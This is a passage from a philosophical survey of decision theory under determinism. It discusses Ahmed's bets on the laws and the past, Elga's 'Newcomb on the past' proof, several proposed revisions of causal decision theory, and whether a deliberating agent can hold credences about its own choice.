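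The weak point is the restriction to *particular* facts. These include the past but not the laws, although the agent is equally certain that it can affect neither. A causal theorist might want to match both, but there would then be nothing to compare, because no two worlds that match in L and in the whole past differ in the agent's answer.

Ahmed concludes that CDT can avoid the problem only through a modification that entails *incompatibilism*, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, and he invites the reader to reject CDT instead. For example, suppose CDT counted an answer as available only if it was consistent with everything outside the agent's influence. If L is true, the past and the laws allow just one answer, so the agent would have no choice to make.

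Dorr disagrees that these are the only possibilities. On his reconstruction, Ahmed argues that a theory has no motivation if it gives up the basic causal idea but stops short of EDT. Dorr replies that a theory can hold the laws fixed, let microscopic details of the past vary, and still get plenty of motivation from Newcomb's problem. People who defend taking both boxes naturally say that they *would* get $1,000 more if they took both. Dorr's account preserves this reasoning because nothing in it makes the contents of the box vary with the choice.

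### Betting on the past

Letting the past vary has its own problem, which another of Ahmed's cases illustrates. An early version appears in his draft *Causal Decision Theory is False* (2010), and both cases are in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

The agent is certain of determinism and must raise or lower its hand. Let *Down* be the claim that the state of the world at some distant time, together with the laws, determines that the agent lowers its hand. In the draft, the time is Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Raising and lowering the hand are bets with these payoffs:

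| | Down is true | Down is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower the hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising pays $9 more in each column, and the agent cannot affect which column it is in. If CDT holds the past fixed, the agent should therefore raise its hand. But an agent that raises its hand was not determined to lower it, so Down is false and the agent loses $1. An agent that lowers its hand wins $1. Under EDT, raising therefore has a value of −1 and lowering has a value of 1.

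Ahmed thinks it obvious that the agent should lower its hand, and reports that everyone he tried the example on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", agreed. To strengthen the intuition, he describes the same bets in terms of the laws. Let N be the claim that the actual laws have always held and will hold for the next five minutes. If the agent raises its hand, it can win $10 only if N is false, and it loses $1 if N is true. Raising is therefore a bet at 10 to 1 that N is false, and the agent is certain that N is true.

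Someone might object that if the past determines what an agent does, the agent does not act freely, and so is not the kind of agent that decision theory should advise. Ahmed answers with a version in which the laws leave room for chance. Let Q be a claim about the distant past that is 20% likely to be true if the agent raises its hand and 80% likely if it lowers it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. Lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but its expected value under EDT is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, compared with 0.2 for lowering. This version removes determinism but loses much of what made the original persuasive, because the bet now looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor, and causal theorists already accept that agents who follow CDT tend to do worse in those.

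Schwarz thinks the agreement about the original bet depends a lot on its wording. If Down is the claim that the past *causes* the agent to lower its hand, the agent can make Down false, so CDT agrees with Ahmed that the agent should lower its hand.

In his 2014 article on the case, Ahmed refers instead to "the true system of laws of the actual world", and Schwarz objects to the word "actual". Consider a bet on the claim that everything is just as it actually is. This sounds like a logical truth, so an agent should bet on it and expect to win. But if the agent had bet against it, the bet itself would have been different from how it actually is, so the agent would have won that bet too. CDT would then seem to recommend betting against a logical truth. Schwarz argues that the sentence expresses two claims, one true in every world and another true only in this one, and that the argument switches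 from the first, which is trivial, to the second, which could easily have been false. In the bet on the past, he argues, the claim about the "actual" laws, read naturally, is again one that the agent can make false by raising its hand.

If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching the agent's hand, as Ahmed suggests, Schwarz's earlier point about bookmakers applies. The payoff depends on the act, so CDT again recommends lowering the hand.

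None of these objections applies if Down names a particular set of laws and the agent simply prefers that Down be true. Schwarz has no strong intuition about this version, but he leans towards raising the hand. Down is in effect a prediction, and it would be good news if the prediction had been that the agent lowers its hand, but the agent has no control over that. Schwarz thinks the serious challenge to CDT is the bet on the laws, and he agrees with Ahmed that the agent should affirm L there. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) also side with Ahmed on the bet on the past. They call it wishful to raise the hand in the hope of $10, since the agent knows that it could win only if the laws were different.

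### Newcomb on the past

Elga's own case about the past, "Newcomb on the past", avoids the problems of wording and payment because H is entirely about the past and there is no bookmaker. Raising the hand is the affirmative answer to H. L and the agent's credences are the same as in "Betting on the laws", but the agent now greatly prefers H to be true, which is worth M to it, and slightly prefers to keep its hand down, which is worth T.

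| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | M | 0 |
| Keep the hand down | M + T | T |

With M = 1,000,000 and T = 1,000, these are the payoffs of the original Newcomb problem. Raising the hand corresponds to taking one box, and keeping it down corresponds to taking both. The causal argument for taking both boxes also applies here, because H is already true or false, the agent cannot affect it, and keeping the hand down is worth T more either way.

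Suppose again that H is 60% likely if L is false, whichever option the agent takes. P(H) is then 0.915. If CDT holds the past fixed, raising the hand is worth 915,000 and keeping it down is worth 916,000. Under EDT, H has a probability of 0.96 given that the agent raises its hand and 0.06 given that it does not, so raising the hand is worth 960,000 and keeping it down is worth 61,000.

The agent has the same credences in both of Elga's cases but different values, so in at least one case it must be ignorant or mistaken about its own values. Elga suggests that rationality may still require such an agent to maximise expected value. Alternatively, one can describe the possibilities without mentioning the agent's values, so that its credences no longer include a mistake about them.

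### Elga's proof

The proof shows that these three claims cannot all be true:

- **Bet:** "Betting on the laws" situations are possible, and in any such situation the agent should affirm L.
- **Two-box:** "Newcomb on the past" situations are possible, and in any such situation the agent should keep its hand down.
- **Suppositional:** Some suppositional decision theory, perhaps one that nobody has formulated yet, gives the correct verdict in all cases of both kinds.

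Assume that all three are true. The theory in Suppositional gives each combination of H and L two probabilities, one on the supposition that the agent raises its hand and one on the supposition that it keeps its hand down. The agent has the same credences in both cases, so the same probabilities apply in both.

| Supposition | H and L | H and not-L | Not-H and L | Not-H and not-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
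| The agent raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| The agent keeps its hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the earlier result about X. H and L cannot both be true if the hand stays down, and H is true whenever L is true and the hand goes up. The other six numbers lie between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1.

In "Betting on the laws", raising the hand is correct if L is true, which has a probability of a on the supposition that the agent raises it. Keeping the hand down is correct if L is false, which has a probability of d + f on the supposition that the agent keeps it down. By Bet, raising the hand must have the higher value:

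(1) d + f < a

In "Newcomb on the past", raising the hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth (M + T)d + Te + Tf, which equals Md + T because d + e + f = 1. By Two-box, keeping the hand down must have the higher value, so

M(a + b) < Md + T, and therefore a + b − d < T/M.

This must hold for all positive values of M and T, because Two-box covers every case of this kind. T/M can be as close to 0 as one likes, so a + b − d cannot be above 0. This gives

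(2) a ≤ d − b

Together, (1) and (2) imply d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. But f and b are probabilities and cannot be negative, so the three claims are inconsistent.

Comparing probabilities leads to the same conclusion. Two-box requires H to be at least as probable supposing the hand stays down as supposing it goes up. If the hand goes up, H is true whenever L is, and if it stays down, H can be true only when L is false. So L must be at least as likely to be false supposing the agent denies it as to be true supposing the agent affirms it. Denying L is then worth at least as much as affirming it, so Bet fails.

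The running example shows where two familiar theories break with the list.

| Theory | a, b, c | d, e, f | Is d + f < a? | Is a + b ≤ d? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.9, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.9, 0.04 | Yes: 0.1 < 0.9 | No: 0.96 > 0.06 |
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | 0.855, 0.06, 0.085 | 0.915, 0.045, 0.04 | No: 0.955 > 0.855 | Yes: 0.915 = 0.915 |

Dorr's version of CDT gives the same numbers as EDT here, assuming that H and L keep their truth values in worlds where L is false. It therefore recommends affirming L, which means rejecting Two-box. Any two of the three claims can be true together. Elga considers it viable to reject any one of the three, and does not say which to reject.

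Elga also proves a related result about what an agent can hold fixed. A claim is *suppositionally independent* of a choice if its probability stays the same whichever option the agent supposes it takes. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2021), Toby Solomon argues that the reasoning behind taking two boxes leads CDT to give positive probability to inconsistent combinations of acts and states, which have no sensible value. Elga draws on Solomon's requirement that whatever an agent cannot causally affect should be suppositionally independent of its choice. In both of Elga's cases, this requirement applies to H and L.

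No supposition function can meet this requirement if P(L) is above one half. On the supposition that the agent raises its hand, L entails H, so P(H) must be at least P(L). On the supposition that it keeps its hand down, H and L cannot both be true, so P(H) and P(L) must add up to at most 1. Both conditions hold only if P(L) is at most one half. In the running example, an agent that kept both credences fixed while supposing that its hand stays down would give 0.9 to L and 0.915 to H, a total of 1.815 for two claims that exclude each other.

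## Changes to decision theory that keep the truthful answer

Most attempts to repair decision theory for deterministic cases focus on L, because Ahmed's bet on the laws is such a clear counterexample to CDT. Few of them discuss X, but their rules apply to it directly, and a repair that works for L often fails for X. In the running example, P(L) = 0.9 whichever answer the agent gives, P(affirm) = 0.95, P(X) = 0.855, and H is 60% likely if L is false.

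### Letting the past vary

Dorr's account of counterfactuals holds the laws fixed and lets microscopic details of the past vary. CDT then gives the same values for L as EDT, 0.9 for affirming and 0.1 for denying, but the problem that L raised on Lewis's account now arises for claims about the past.

Williamson and Sandgren illustrate this with a case called "Betting on History". A researcher who is convinced of determinism is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and must either endorse or deny the claim that it was. On Dorr's account, the past would have been different if the researcher had given the other answer, so a denial would do no worse than an endorsement.

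The same can happen with H. If L is true, either answer to H would be correct on Dorr's account, because the past would have led to that answer. Only the worlds where L is false affect which answer is better. If H is 60% likely in those worlds, affirming H is worth 0.96 and denying it is worth 0.94. If H were only 40% likely there, the values would be reversed, and the agent should deny H despite having a credence of 0.895 in it.

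Dorr's defence is that the differences in the past would be tiny. People spend their lives trying to discover the laws, but hardly anyone tries to discover the exact arrangement of atoms at some past moment. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this may excuse an odd-sounding counterfactual, but it is "cold comfort" to someone who has lost money betting against a claim they were sure of.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

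Gallow tries to avoid both miracles and changes to the past. As *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains, his theory uses *causal models*, which are sets of equations that specify how some variables depend on others. Let B be 1 if someone bets on heads, F be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if the person wins, with each variable 0 otherwise. The equation is W = B × F. It is correct only if:

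- the variables are distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible
- the equation holds in the closest worlds for each pair of values of B and F
- B and F do not depend on each other

A counterfactual is true if some correct model yields it.

One correct model contains the agent's answer and L, and in that model L keeps its truth value when the answer changes. Affirming L is therefore worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. Another correct model contains the answer and H. In "Newcomb on the past", H stays fixed in that model, so the agent should keep its hand down. Elga proved that no suppositional theory can give both verdicts.

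Gallow can combine them because he gives up a rule of inference. If the agent had answered differently, the laws would have been the same, and the past would have been the same, but it does not follow that *both* would have been. No correct model includes the answer, L and H together, because L and H cannot both be true if the agent denies.

For the same reason, X can't appear in a model alongside the answer, which is why the theory gives no verdict on deals that combine the laws and the past. One could leave X out of the model. Suppose someone pays a prize for a correct answer about X. The agent gets the prize if it denies X or if L is true. A model with just the answer, L and the prize seems to meet Gallow's conditions, and it gives 1 for denying X and 0.9 for affirming it. So the theory either gives no verdict on X or favours denying it.

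Schwarz also argues that the choice of variables can undo Gallow's results about the past. Suppose the laws have a certain form with one constant, which is actually 1 but could have been 0. An agent is sure that some past event happened, and declines to bet that it did not. Had the constant been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history in which the event never happened and the agent took the bet. A model can include a variable for the form of the laws and leave out the constant. All combinations of values for the model's variables are then possible, and the model implies that the agent would have won the bet if they had taken it.

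Gallow's reply to a different objection in the post's comments leaves room for a rule that only natural enough variables can enter into causal relations. Such a rule might exclude the variable for the form of the laws. Schwarz worries that any such rule would also exclude a variable Gallow needs, the one for whether the laws hold.

### Letting context decide

McNamara thinks that no single account of counterfactuals fits every context. In a well-known pair of examples, whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea depends on whether the conversation is about modern technology or the technology of his time. In a decision, the context supplies a question, such as "How much money is in the opaque box?", and the agent holds the answer fixed while it compares its options. The possible answers must be causally independent of the options, and each must be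 compatible with every option.

Of the questions "Is L true?" and "Is X true?", only the first meets these conditions. With L held fixed, affirming L is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1, while affirming X is worth 0.9 and denying it 1. For a bet closely resembling X, about what the past and the laws together determine, McNamara uses a trivial question with only one possible answer. The theory then agrees with EDT, which also gives 0.9 for affirming X and 1 for denying it.

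In "Newcomb on the past", two questions favour different options. "Is H true?" favours keeping the hand down. The other question, which favours raising it, has three possible answers: L is true, only H is true, or neither is. Its answer also determines what each option would pay, because if L is true, H is true just when the agent raises its hand. When two questions favour different options, McNamara's rule is to use the most detailed question that is coarser than both. Here that is the trivial question, so the theory recommends raising the hand, as EDT does.

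In the ordinary Newcomb problem, McNamara finds only one relevant question and recommends taking both boxes. Zach Barnett asked why "Is the predictor accurate?" is not a second relevant question, since it would favour taking one box. McNamara's first answer is that holding the predictor's accuracy fixed means letting the past vary with the choice, which is backtracking. But this objection would also count against holding L fixed in "Newcomb on the past", which lets the past vary with the choice too. McNamara's second and better answer is that the agent's choice can affect whether the prediction is accurate but can't affect L.

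None of these accounts of counterfactuals ranks affirming X above denying it, and no new account could. Any theory that evaluates a denial using only possible worlds where the agent denies X gives the denial the maximum value of 1, so affirming X can at most equal it.

### Discarding outcomes that would break the laws

Another approach changes which outcomes enter the calculation. Sandgren and Williamson describe Simone, who is 99% confident of a claim about the past. She can bet on it, winning a car if it is true and losing $10 if it is false. She also knows that the claim, together with the laws, determines that she will not bet. CDT with the past held fixed tells her to bet, although betting can only lose her $10.

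Their *Selective CDT* is the theory behind the verdict on the physicist friend's news, and it discards outcomes that the agent knows would violate the laws. In the formula below, D_A is the claim that one of the dependency hypotheses that would make option A violate the laws is true:

value of A = Σ P(K | not-D_A) × v(A, K)

Simone ignores the outcome in which she wins the car, so betting is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0. Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is EDT in disguise. They argue that Simone ignores the car because winning it would break the laws, not because betting would be bad news. In the ordinary Newcomb problem no outcome breaks the laws, so the agent still takes both boxes.

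When the question is whether L is true, L is compatible with both answers, so Selective CDT has nothing to ignore and gives the same verdict as CDT. It therefore needs some other account of why L stays fixed. With such an account, affirming L is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1.

When the question is X, denying is again worth 1. Affirming is worth 0.855 if the states are X and not-X. A finer division would separate the worlds where L is true and the past leads to a denial, and the agent could then ignore those worlds when it evaluates affirming. This would raise the value of affirming to 0.855 / 0.955, or about 0.895. The agent should deny X under either division, because affirming is worth less than 1 in both.

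The rule's verdict on "Newcomb on the past" depends on how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break the laws. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, and do not choose between them. The agent is only 90% confident of L, so if the rule requires certainty, the agent ignores no outcomes and keeps its hand down. If 90% confidence is enough, the agent ignores both the outcome where H is true and its hand stays down and the outcome where H is false and it raises its hand. Raising the hand is then worth 1,000,000 and keeping it down is worth 1,000.

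Teddy Seidenfeld raises the related objection that a tiny drop in confidence should not reverse what an agent ought to do. Sandgren and Williamson answer that the drop from certainty to near-certainty can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and an unlikely one.

### Assuming that each option is possible

Kment starts from the idea that an agent should defer to a better-informed version of itself that knows every fact the decision cannot affect. The agent doesn't know what value that version would assign to each option, so it uses its best estimate. If the unaffected facts rule an option out, the better-informed version cannot assign it a value. Kment concludes that the agent should estimate each option's value on the assumption that those facts leave the option possible.

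This is why the theory agrees with EDT when the agent is certain of determinism, because an option is then possible only if the agent takes it. Such an agent affirms L, denies X and raises its hand in "Newcomb on the past". It also takes only one box in an ordinary Newcomb problem, which is hard for a causal theorist to accept.

The results are different if L is the only deterministic theory the agent takes seriously, and the choice is a matter of chance if L is false. An affirmation is then possible if L is true and the past leads to an affirmation (0.855) or if L is false (0.1). A denial is possible if L is true and the past leads to a denial (0.045) or if L is false (0.1). This gives:

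- affirming L is worth 0.855 / 0.955, or about 0.895
- denying L is worth 0.1 / 0.145, or about 0.690

The agent still affirms L. It still denies X, since denying X is worth 1 and affirming it is worth 0.895. It also still raises its hand in "Newcomb on the past", where raising it is worth about 958,000 and not raising it about 415,000.

But the verdict on L depends on how confident the agent is that it will affirm L. Suppose the agent becomes 99% confident that it will affirm L, and nothing else changes. Affirming L is now worth 0.891 / 0.991, or about 0.899, and denying it is worth 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.917, so the agent should deny L. When it considers denying, it sets aside the worlds where L is true and the past leads to an affirmation. These are now nearly all the worlds where L is true, so L is false in most of the worlds that remain.

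Under these assumptions, the theory recommends denying L whenever P(affirm) × P(deny) is less than (P(not-L) / P(L))². For P(L) = 0.9, this happens when the agent is more than about 98.8% sure which answer it will give. Stronger evidence for L moves the threshold closer to certainty but never removes it. This example needs only an agent that has good evidence for L and can predict its own answer with confidence, so the problem does not depend on the unusual set-up of Kment's own example, in which an agent should deny a law it thinks 70% likely.

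### Treating the laws as a predictor

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts that X has probability 0 on the supposition that the agent denies it, but tries to keep both verdicts in Elga's proof. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of what the agent will do. As an agent leans towards an option, it becomes more confident that the predictor predicted that option, and this can change what the options are worth under CDT.

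In one of Fusco's examples, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that it would go there. An agent that is 75% confident of staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. But if it gets on the bus and becomes almost certain of going, going is worth almost $15 and staying almost nothing. On Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, an agent moves towards whatever currently looks better, so this one stays in Hoboken. Fusco would permit either choice, because an option only has to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it is still at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is almost certain of taking it.

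Elga's proof uses the same credences for both of his cases. Fusco replies that an agent can start both cases with the same credences but have different ones by the time it acts. It can become confident that it will raise its hand when the question is L, and that it will not in "Newcomb on the past".

This reply seems to leave the conflict in place. Fusco also holds that in "Newcomb on the past", keeping the hand down is better however confident the agent is of raising it. Suppose an agent faces that problem with the credences of an agent that has just settled on affirming L. Those credences must make affirming L at least as good as denying it, since the affirmation was ratifiable. They must also make keeping the hand down better than raising it, for any positive prizes. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences can do both. So either affirming L is not ratifiable or raising the hand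 sometimes is, unless the agent's way of supposing an option changes with the prizes on offer.

Deliberation does not change the verdict on X. Denying X is worth 1 whatever the agent expects to do. Even an agent that is almost certain it will affirm X values affirming it at only about 0.9, so only denial is ratifiable.

### Counting a denial of X as false

Savage's formula, with X and not-X as its states, favours affirming X by 0.855 to 0.145. This is because it counts a denial as false in worlds where X is true, although nobody denies X in those worlds. *Decision-making under determinism* looks for a way to justify these states. One suggestion is that the laws specify the results of *interventions*, in which something replaces one event with another. X would then entail both that the agent affirms X and that the answer would be false if a denial replaced the affirmation. The denial would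 be false because of what it means and because X is true, and it would not cause the falsehood.

Schwarz's other suggestion uses conditional chances. In Skyrms's version of CDT, the value of A is Σ P(K) × Σ Ch_K(C | A) × v(C), where K ranges over hypotheses about the chances, C ranges over outcomes, and Ch_K(C | A) is the chance of C given A according to K. If X is true, the chance of a denial is 0, so the usual definition of conditional chance would divide by 0. But we can treat conditional chances as basic and stipulate that, if X is true, the chance of answering falsely given a denial is 1. The values are again 0.855 and 0.145. Williamson and Sandgren suggest a similar stipulation for L.

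It is harder to explain why the stipulation is correct. Skyrms analyses the chance of an event in a world as a prior credence conditional on a certain set of worlds that includes that world. For a denial to have a chance of 1 of being false, the set for X would need to include worlds where L is true and the agent denies. In those worlds the past leads to a denial, so H is false, X is false and the denial is true.

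Williamson and Sandgren also propose adding *impossible worlds*, which represent ways things could not be. They draw on Daniel Nolan, who uses such worlds to explain how the laws and the past could both have been the same if someone had acted differently. If X is true, the closest world where the agent denies it is an impossible one that combines the actual laws and past with a denial they rule out. The denial is false in that world, so the values for X are again 0.855 and 0.145.

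Not every impossible world can count as close. A world where every claim is true is much less like ours than one where Hobbes secretly squared the circle. Williamson and Sandgren therefore require close worlds to contain as few impossibilities as they can. Otherwise, the closest world where an agent doesn't endorse L might be one where it also endorses L, because that world would match the actual one in an extra respect.

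Their alternative proposal uses only possible worlds and relies on *rigid designators*, expressions that refer to the same thing even when used to describe other possibilities. If "the actual world" is rigid and L is true, then "L is true in the actual world" would still have been true if the agent had denied L. On this reading, affirming L is worth 0.9. Reading X the same way makes affirming it worth 0.855 and denying it worth 0.145.

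But someone could stipulate that the question is about L itself, not the actual world. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this version is not a coherent decision, because the agent's choice would make a difference to which dependency hypothesis is true. They think people who feel they should affirm L are really thinking about the actual laws.

Ralph Wedgwood's *benchmark theory* shows that giving up the suppositional form is not enough to favour affirming X. In each state, the theory compares an option's value with a benchmark, such as the average value of the available options, and weights the difference by the probability of the state given the option. In "Newcomb on the past", keeping the hand down is T/2 above the benchmark whether or not H is true, so the agent keeps it down. For L, affirming scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 and denying scores −0.4.

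These are again the two verdicts in Elga's proof. For X, affirming also scores 0.4, but denying scores 0.5. Because P(X | deny) is 0, the theory gives no weight to the worlds where X is true when scoring a denial, even though it may count a denial as false in those worlds.

### The cost of valuing an impossible outcome

Schwarz is uneasy about the theories that affirm X. Suppose someone says that the agent would have answered falsely if it had denied X. We can ask whether, in that case, L and H would both still have been true and whether the agent would have denied X. If the answer is "yes" each time, the outcome is contradictory, and it is unclear what value it has. If the answers don't combine into a single outcome, it is unclear how to calculate the option's value.

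The worry matters in practice because whether the agent should affirm X depends on z, the value of denying X while X is true. Affirming is worth 0.855 and denying is worth 0.145 + 0.855z, so the agent should affirm only if z is below about 0.83. The meaning of a denial suggests that z should be 0, since the agent would be denying a truth. But every denial of X that could ever take place is true, which suggests that z should be 1, and no possible observation could settle which value is right.

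A worse problem arises with X′, the theory with the same laws as X and a past that leads to its own denial. If impossible worlds are allowed, an agent with a credence of 0.855 in X′ values affirming X′ at 0.855, because X′ would still have been true if the agent had affirmed it. Yet no affirmation of X′ can be true. Williamson and Sandgren see this problem in their example of the physicist friend, and to solve it they add Selective CDT, which removes the impossible outcome in which an affirmation of X′ succeeds. But Selective CDT also removes the impossible outcome in which a denial of X fails, and that outcome was the only reason to affirm X. An agent who follows their combined theory therefore denies both X and X′.

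Counting every impossible outcome as a failure instead would make denying X worth 0.145 and affirming X′ worth 0. The agent would then affirm X and deny X′, as many people think it should, but the rule would also penalise any answer that the agent doesn't expect to give. If P(affirm) were 0.05, affirming L would succeed only in the 4.5% of cases where L is true and the past leads to an affirmation. Denying L would be worth 0.1, so the agent would have to deny a set of laws that it thinks 90% likely to be true.

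### Whether these are decisions at all

Perhaps the agent in X has no real choice, so no theory should give a verdict on the case. Sandgren and Williamson discuss two versions of this view. One is Jordan Howard Sobel's argument that an agent in such a case cannot consistently think that both actions are open to it. The argument would apply to every choice made by someone who believes in determinism, so it implies that such a person never decides anything.

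James Joyce gives a more careful version, in which whether an agent faces a decision depends on how one describes the states. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella faces a decision if the states are "rain" and "no rain". If the states instead specify what the laws determine the person to do, thinking about them is "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". Joyce can therefore accept that people make decisions in a deterministic world but deny that they do so when the payoffs depend on what the laws and the past determine.

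On this view, the question about L is a genuine decision, since neither L nor its negation entails an answer. The question about X is not a genuine decision if X is treated as a state. But L and not-L also settle which answers to X are correct, and both leave the agent free to affirm or deny X. If L and not-L are the states, the agent does face a decision, and it should deny X. Someone who says that there is no decision has to explain why the agent may not use L and not-L as the states.

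Fusco interprets Joyce slightly differently, as saying that decision theory can ignore the possibilities in which a deterministic theory is true, because one of the agent's options would then be impossible. If that applied to the question about L, the agent would consider only worlds where L is false, and would have to deny L however good the evidence for L was.

Sandgren and Williamson object that agents in these cases still need advice, and that the right advice depends on what they believe. In one of their examples, there are three hypotheses about what the past and the laws determine:

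| | P (determines the second bet) | Q (determines the first bet) | R (determines the first bet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| Second bet | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q and Ian is practically certain of R. It seems clear that Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first. But if neither of them faces a decision, there is no advice to give either of them.

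The same is true of X. An agent that gives L a credence of 0.01 should obviously deny X, and its evidence and every theory in this debate support doing so. But X entails that the agent affirms. If that entailment were enough to rule out a decision, the agent would have no reason to deny a theory it considers hopeless.

A more modest view is that the agent faces a decision, but the right answer depends on how one describes it. McNamara has some sympathy with this view about Ahmed's bet on the past, but rejects it because one of the bets there seems plainly self-defeating. In the case of X, Savage's formula recommends affirming X if the states are X and not-X, but denying it if they are L and not-L. The view would explain why people disagree about X but not about an agent that thinks L is almost certainly false. It would also mean that evidence and a love of truth do not always determine what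 to answer. Schwarz does not go that far in *Decision-making under determinism*. He thinks the agent should accept X, but ends the post without a theory that fully explains why.

### How the theories compare

The table uses the credences of the running example. The entries for Kment's theory are the same whether or not the agent's choice would be a matter of chance if L were false. "Open" means the theory gives no verdict or its verdict depends on a choice its defenders have not made.

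| Theory | L | X | "Newcomb on the past" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Affirm | Deny | Raise the hand |
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | Deny | Deny | Keep it down |
| CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals | Affirm | Deny | Raise the hand |
| CDT with Gallow's counterfactuals | Affirm | Open | Keep it down |
| McNamara's contextual CDT | Affirm | Deny | Raise the hand |
| Selective CDT, with L held fixed | Affirm | Deny | Open |
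| Kment's theory | Affirm | Deny | Raise the hand |
| Fusco's theory, as Fusco applies it to Elga's cases | Affirm | Deny | Keep it down |
| Benchmark theory | Affirm | Deny | Keep it down |
| Savage's formula, with the claim in question and its negation as states | Affirm | Affirm | Keep it down |
| CDT with basic conditional chances | Affirm | Affirm | Keep it down |
| CDT with impossible worlds | Affirm | Affirm | Keep it down |
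| CDT with rigid designators | Affirm | Affirm | Keep it down |
| Joyce's view | Open | No decision, if X is a state | Open |

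## What an agent can believe about a choice it has yet to make

Most calculations so far have assumed that the agent is 95% confident it will affirm X, the conjunction of the deterministic laws (L) and the claim about the past (H). This figure matters because the agent can't be more confident that X is true than that it will affirm X. But the agent is still deciding whether to affirm X, and what it can believe about that decision isn't obvious. It might be certain of its answer in advance, though some philosophers think it can't have any credence about its answer. If it does have one, that credence may change as it deliberates.

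### When the agent is certain it will affirm

Suppose P(affirm) = 1 and P(L) = 0.9. X is true exactly when L is true and the agent affirms, so P(X) is also 0.9. The evidence-following rule assigns 0.9 to affirming and 0.1 to denying. EDT also assigns 0.9 to affirming. Its value for denying is P(not-X | deny), but the usual definition of conditional probability divides by P(deny), which is 0. So EDT seems to have no value for denying to compare with 0.9.

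One response is that the agent should never be completely certain what it will do. Many philosophers accept *regularity*, the principle that anything possible has a probability above zero. Let P(deny) be a tiny number ε. X is false in every world where the agent denies it, so

P(not-X | deny) = ε / ε = 1.

The result is the same whether ε is one in twenty or one in a billion.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects regularity and prefers to treat conditional probability as basic rather than define it as a ratio. He argues that the probability of a claim given itself should be 1, even if the claim has no probability of its own. So P(deny | deny) = 1 and P(affirm | deny) = 0. Since X entails affirming, P(X | deny) = 0, and denying X is again worth 1.

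In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz stipulated that if X is true, the conditional chance that a denial is false is 1. No such stipulation can work for conditional credences, because a false denial of X would require X to be true while the agent denies it, and a probability function must assign that contradiction probability 0.

If the agent is certain it will affirm L, the value of denying L depends on P(L | deny), which the agent's other credences don't settle. That probability could be 0.9, as in the running example. But if the agent thinks that only a breakdown in the laws could lead it to deny L, then P(L | deny) is close to 0 and EDT recommends denying L. The verdict on X, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the agent imagines the unlikely denial.

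### Whether deliberation rules out credences about one's own options

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that an agent cannot rationally have credences about which option it will choose while it is deliberating. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Other people can have such credences, and so can the agent before it starts deliberating.

Spohn argues that an agent's credences about its own choice serve no purpose. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable it considers that act, so nobody could discover these credences from its choices. He also argues that a credence should be reflected in the odds at which someone will bet. Suppose a diner slightly prefers red wine to white. One bet costs $9 and returns $10 if she orders white, and another costs $1 and returns $2 if she orders white. If the bets were on an event she didn't control, the first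 would be worth taking only if her credence were above 0.9, and the second only if it were above 0.5. But she can make $1 from either bet just by ordering white, so the odds make no difference to her.

Levi's main argument concerns the purpose of a theory of choice:

- A rational agent with credences about its options must be certain that it will choose rationally.
- It therefore gives no credence to choosing any option that its theory of choice forbids.
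- An option that the agent is certain it won't choose is not one it can deliberate about.
- So the theory never rules out any option that the agent can deliberate about, which makes the theory pointless.

Levi concludes that an agent should not have credences about a choice it has yet to make. Hájek rejects several steps in the argument. He replies that an agent may doubt its own rationality, or may be certain that it will choose rationally without having worked out which option is rational. He also replies that someone who is certain she will order red wine is still able to order white. Likewise, an agent that is certain it will affirm X can still deny X, so it makes sense to ask what a denial would be worth.

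Hájek argues against Spohn that credences are not betting odds, because a bet can affect the event it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. He also thinks decision theory does use credences about acts. EDT's usual formula divides by them, and CDT needs them when an act is evidence about what depends causally on what.

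His other objection is that the gaps would spread. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about going to Iraq, he can have none about whether she will worry.

In the case of X, the gap in the agent's credences would extend to the distant past. In the running example, P(H) is 0.9 × P(affirm) + 0.06. If the agent has no credence about affirming, its other credences imply only that P(H) is between 0.06 and 0.96. When it started to deliberate, the agent would have to give up its opinion about the state of the world in 1900, and it would get that opinion back after answering.

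The probability of X would lie somewhere between 0 and 0.9, so the evidence-following rule could not determine whether to affirm X. EDT with basic conditional probabilities would still assign 0.9 to affirming X and 1 to denying it. So if Levi and Spohn are right, a deliberating agent can't have strong evidence for X, which weakens only the case for affirming X.

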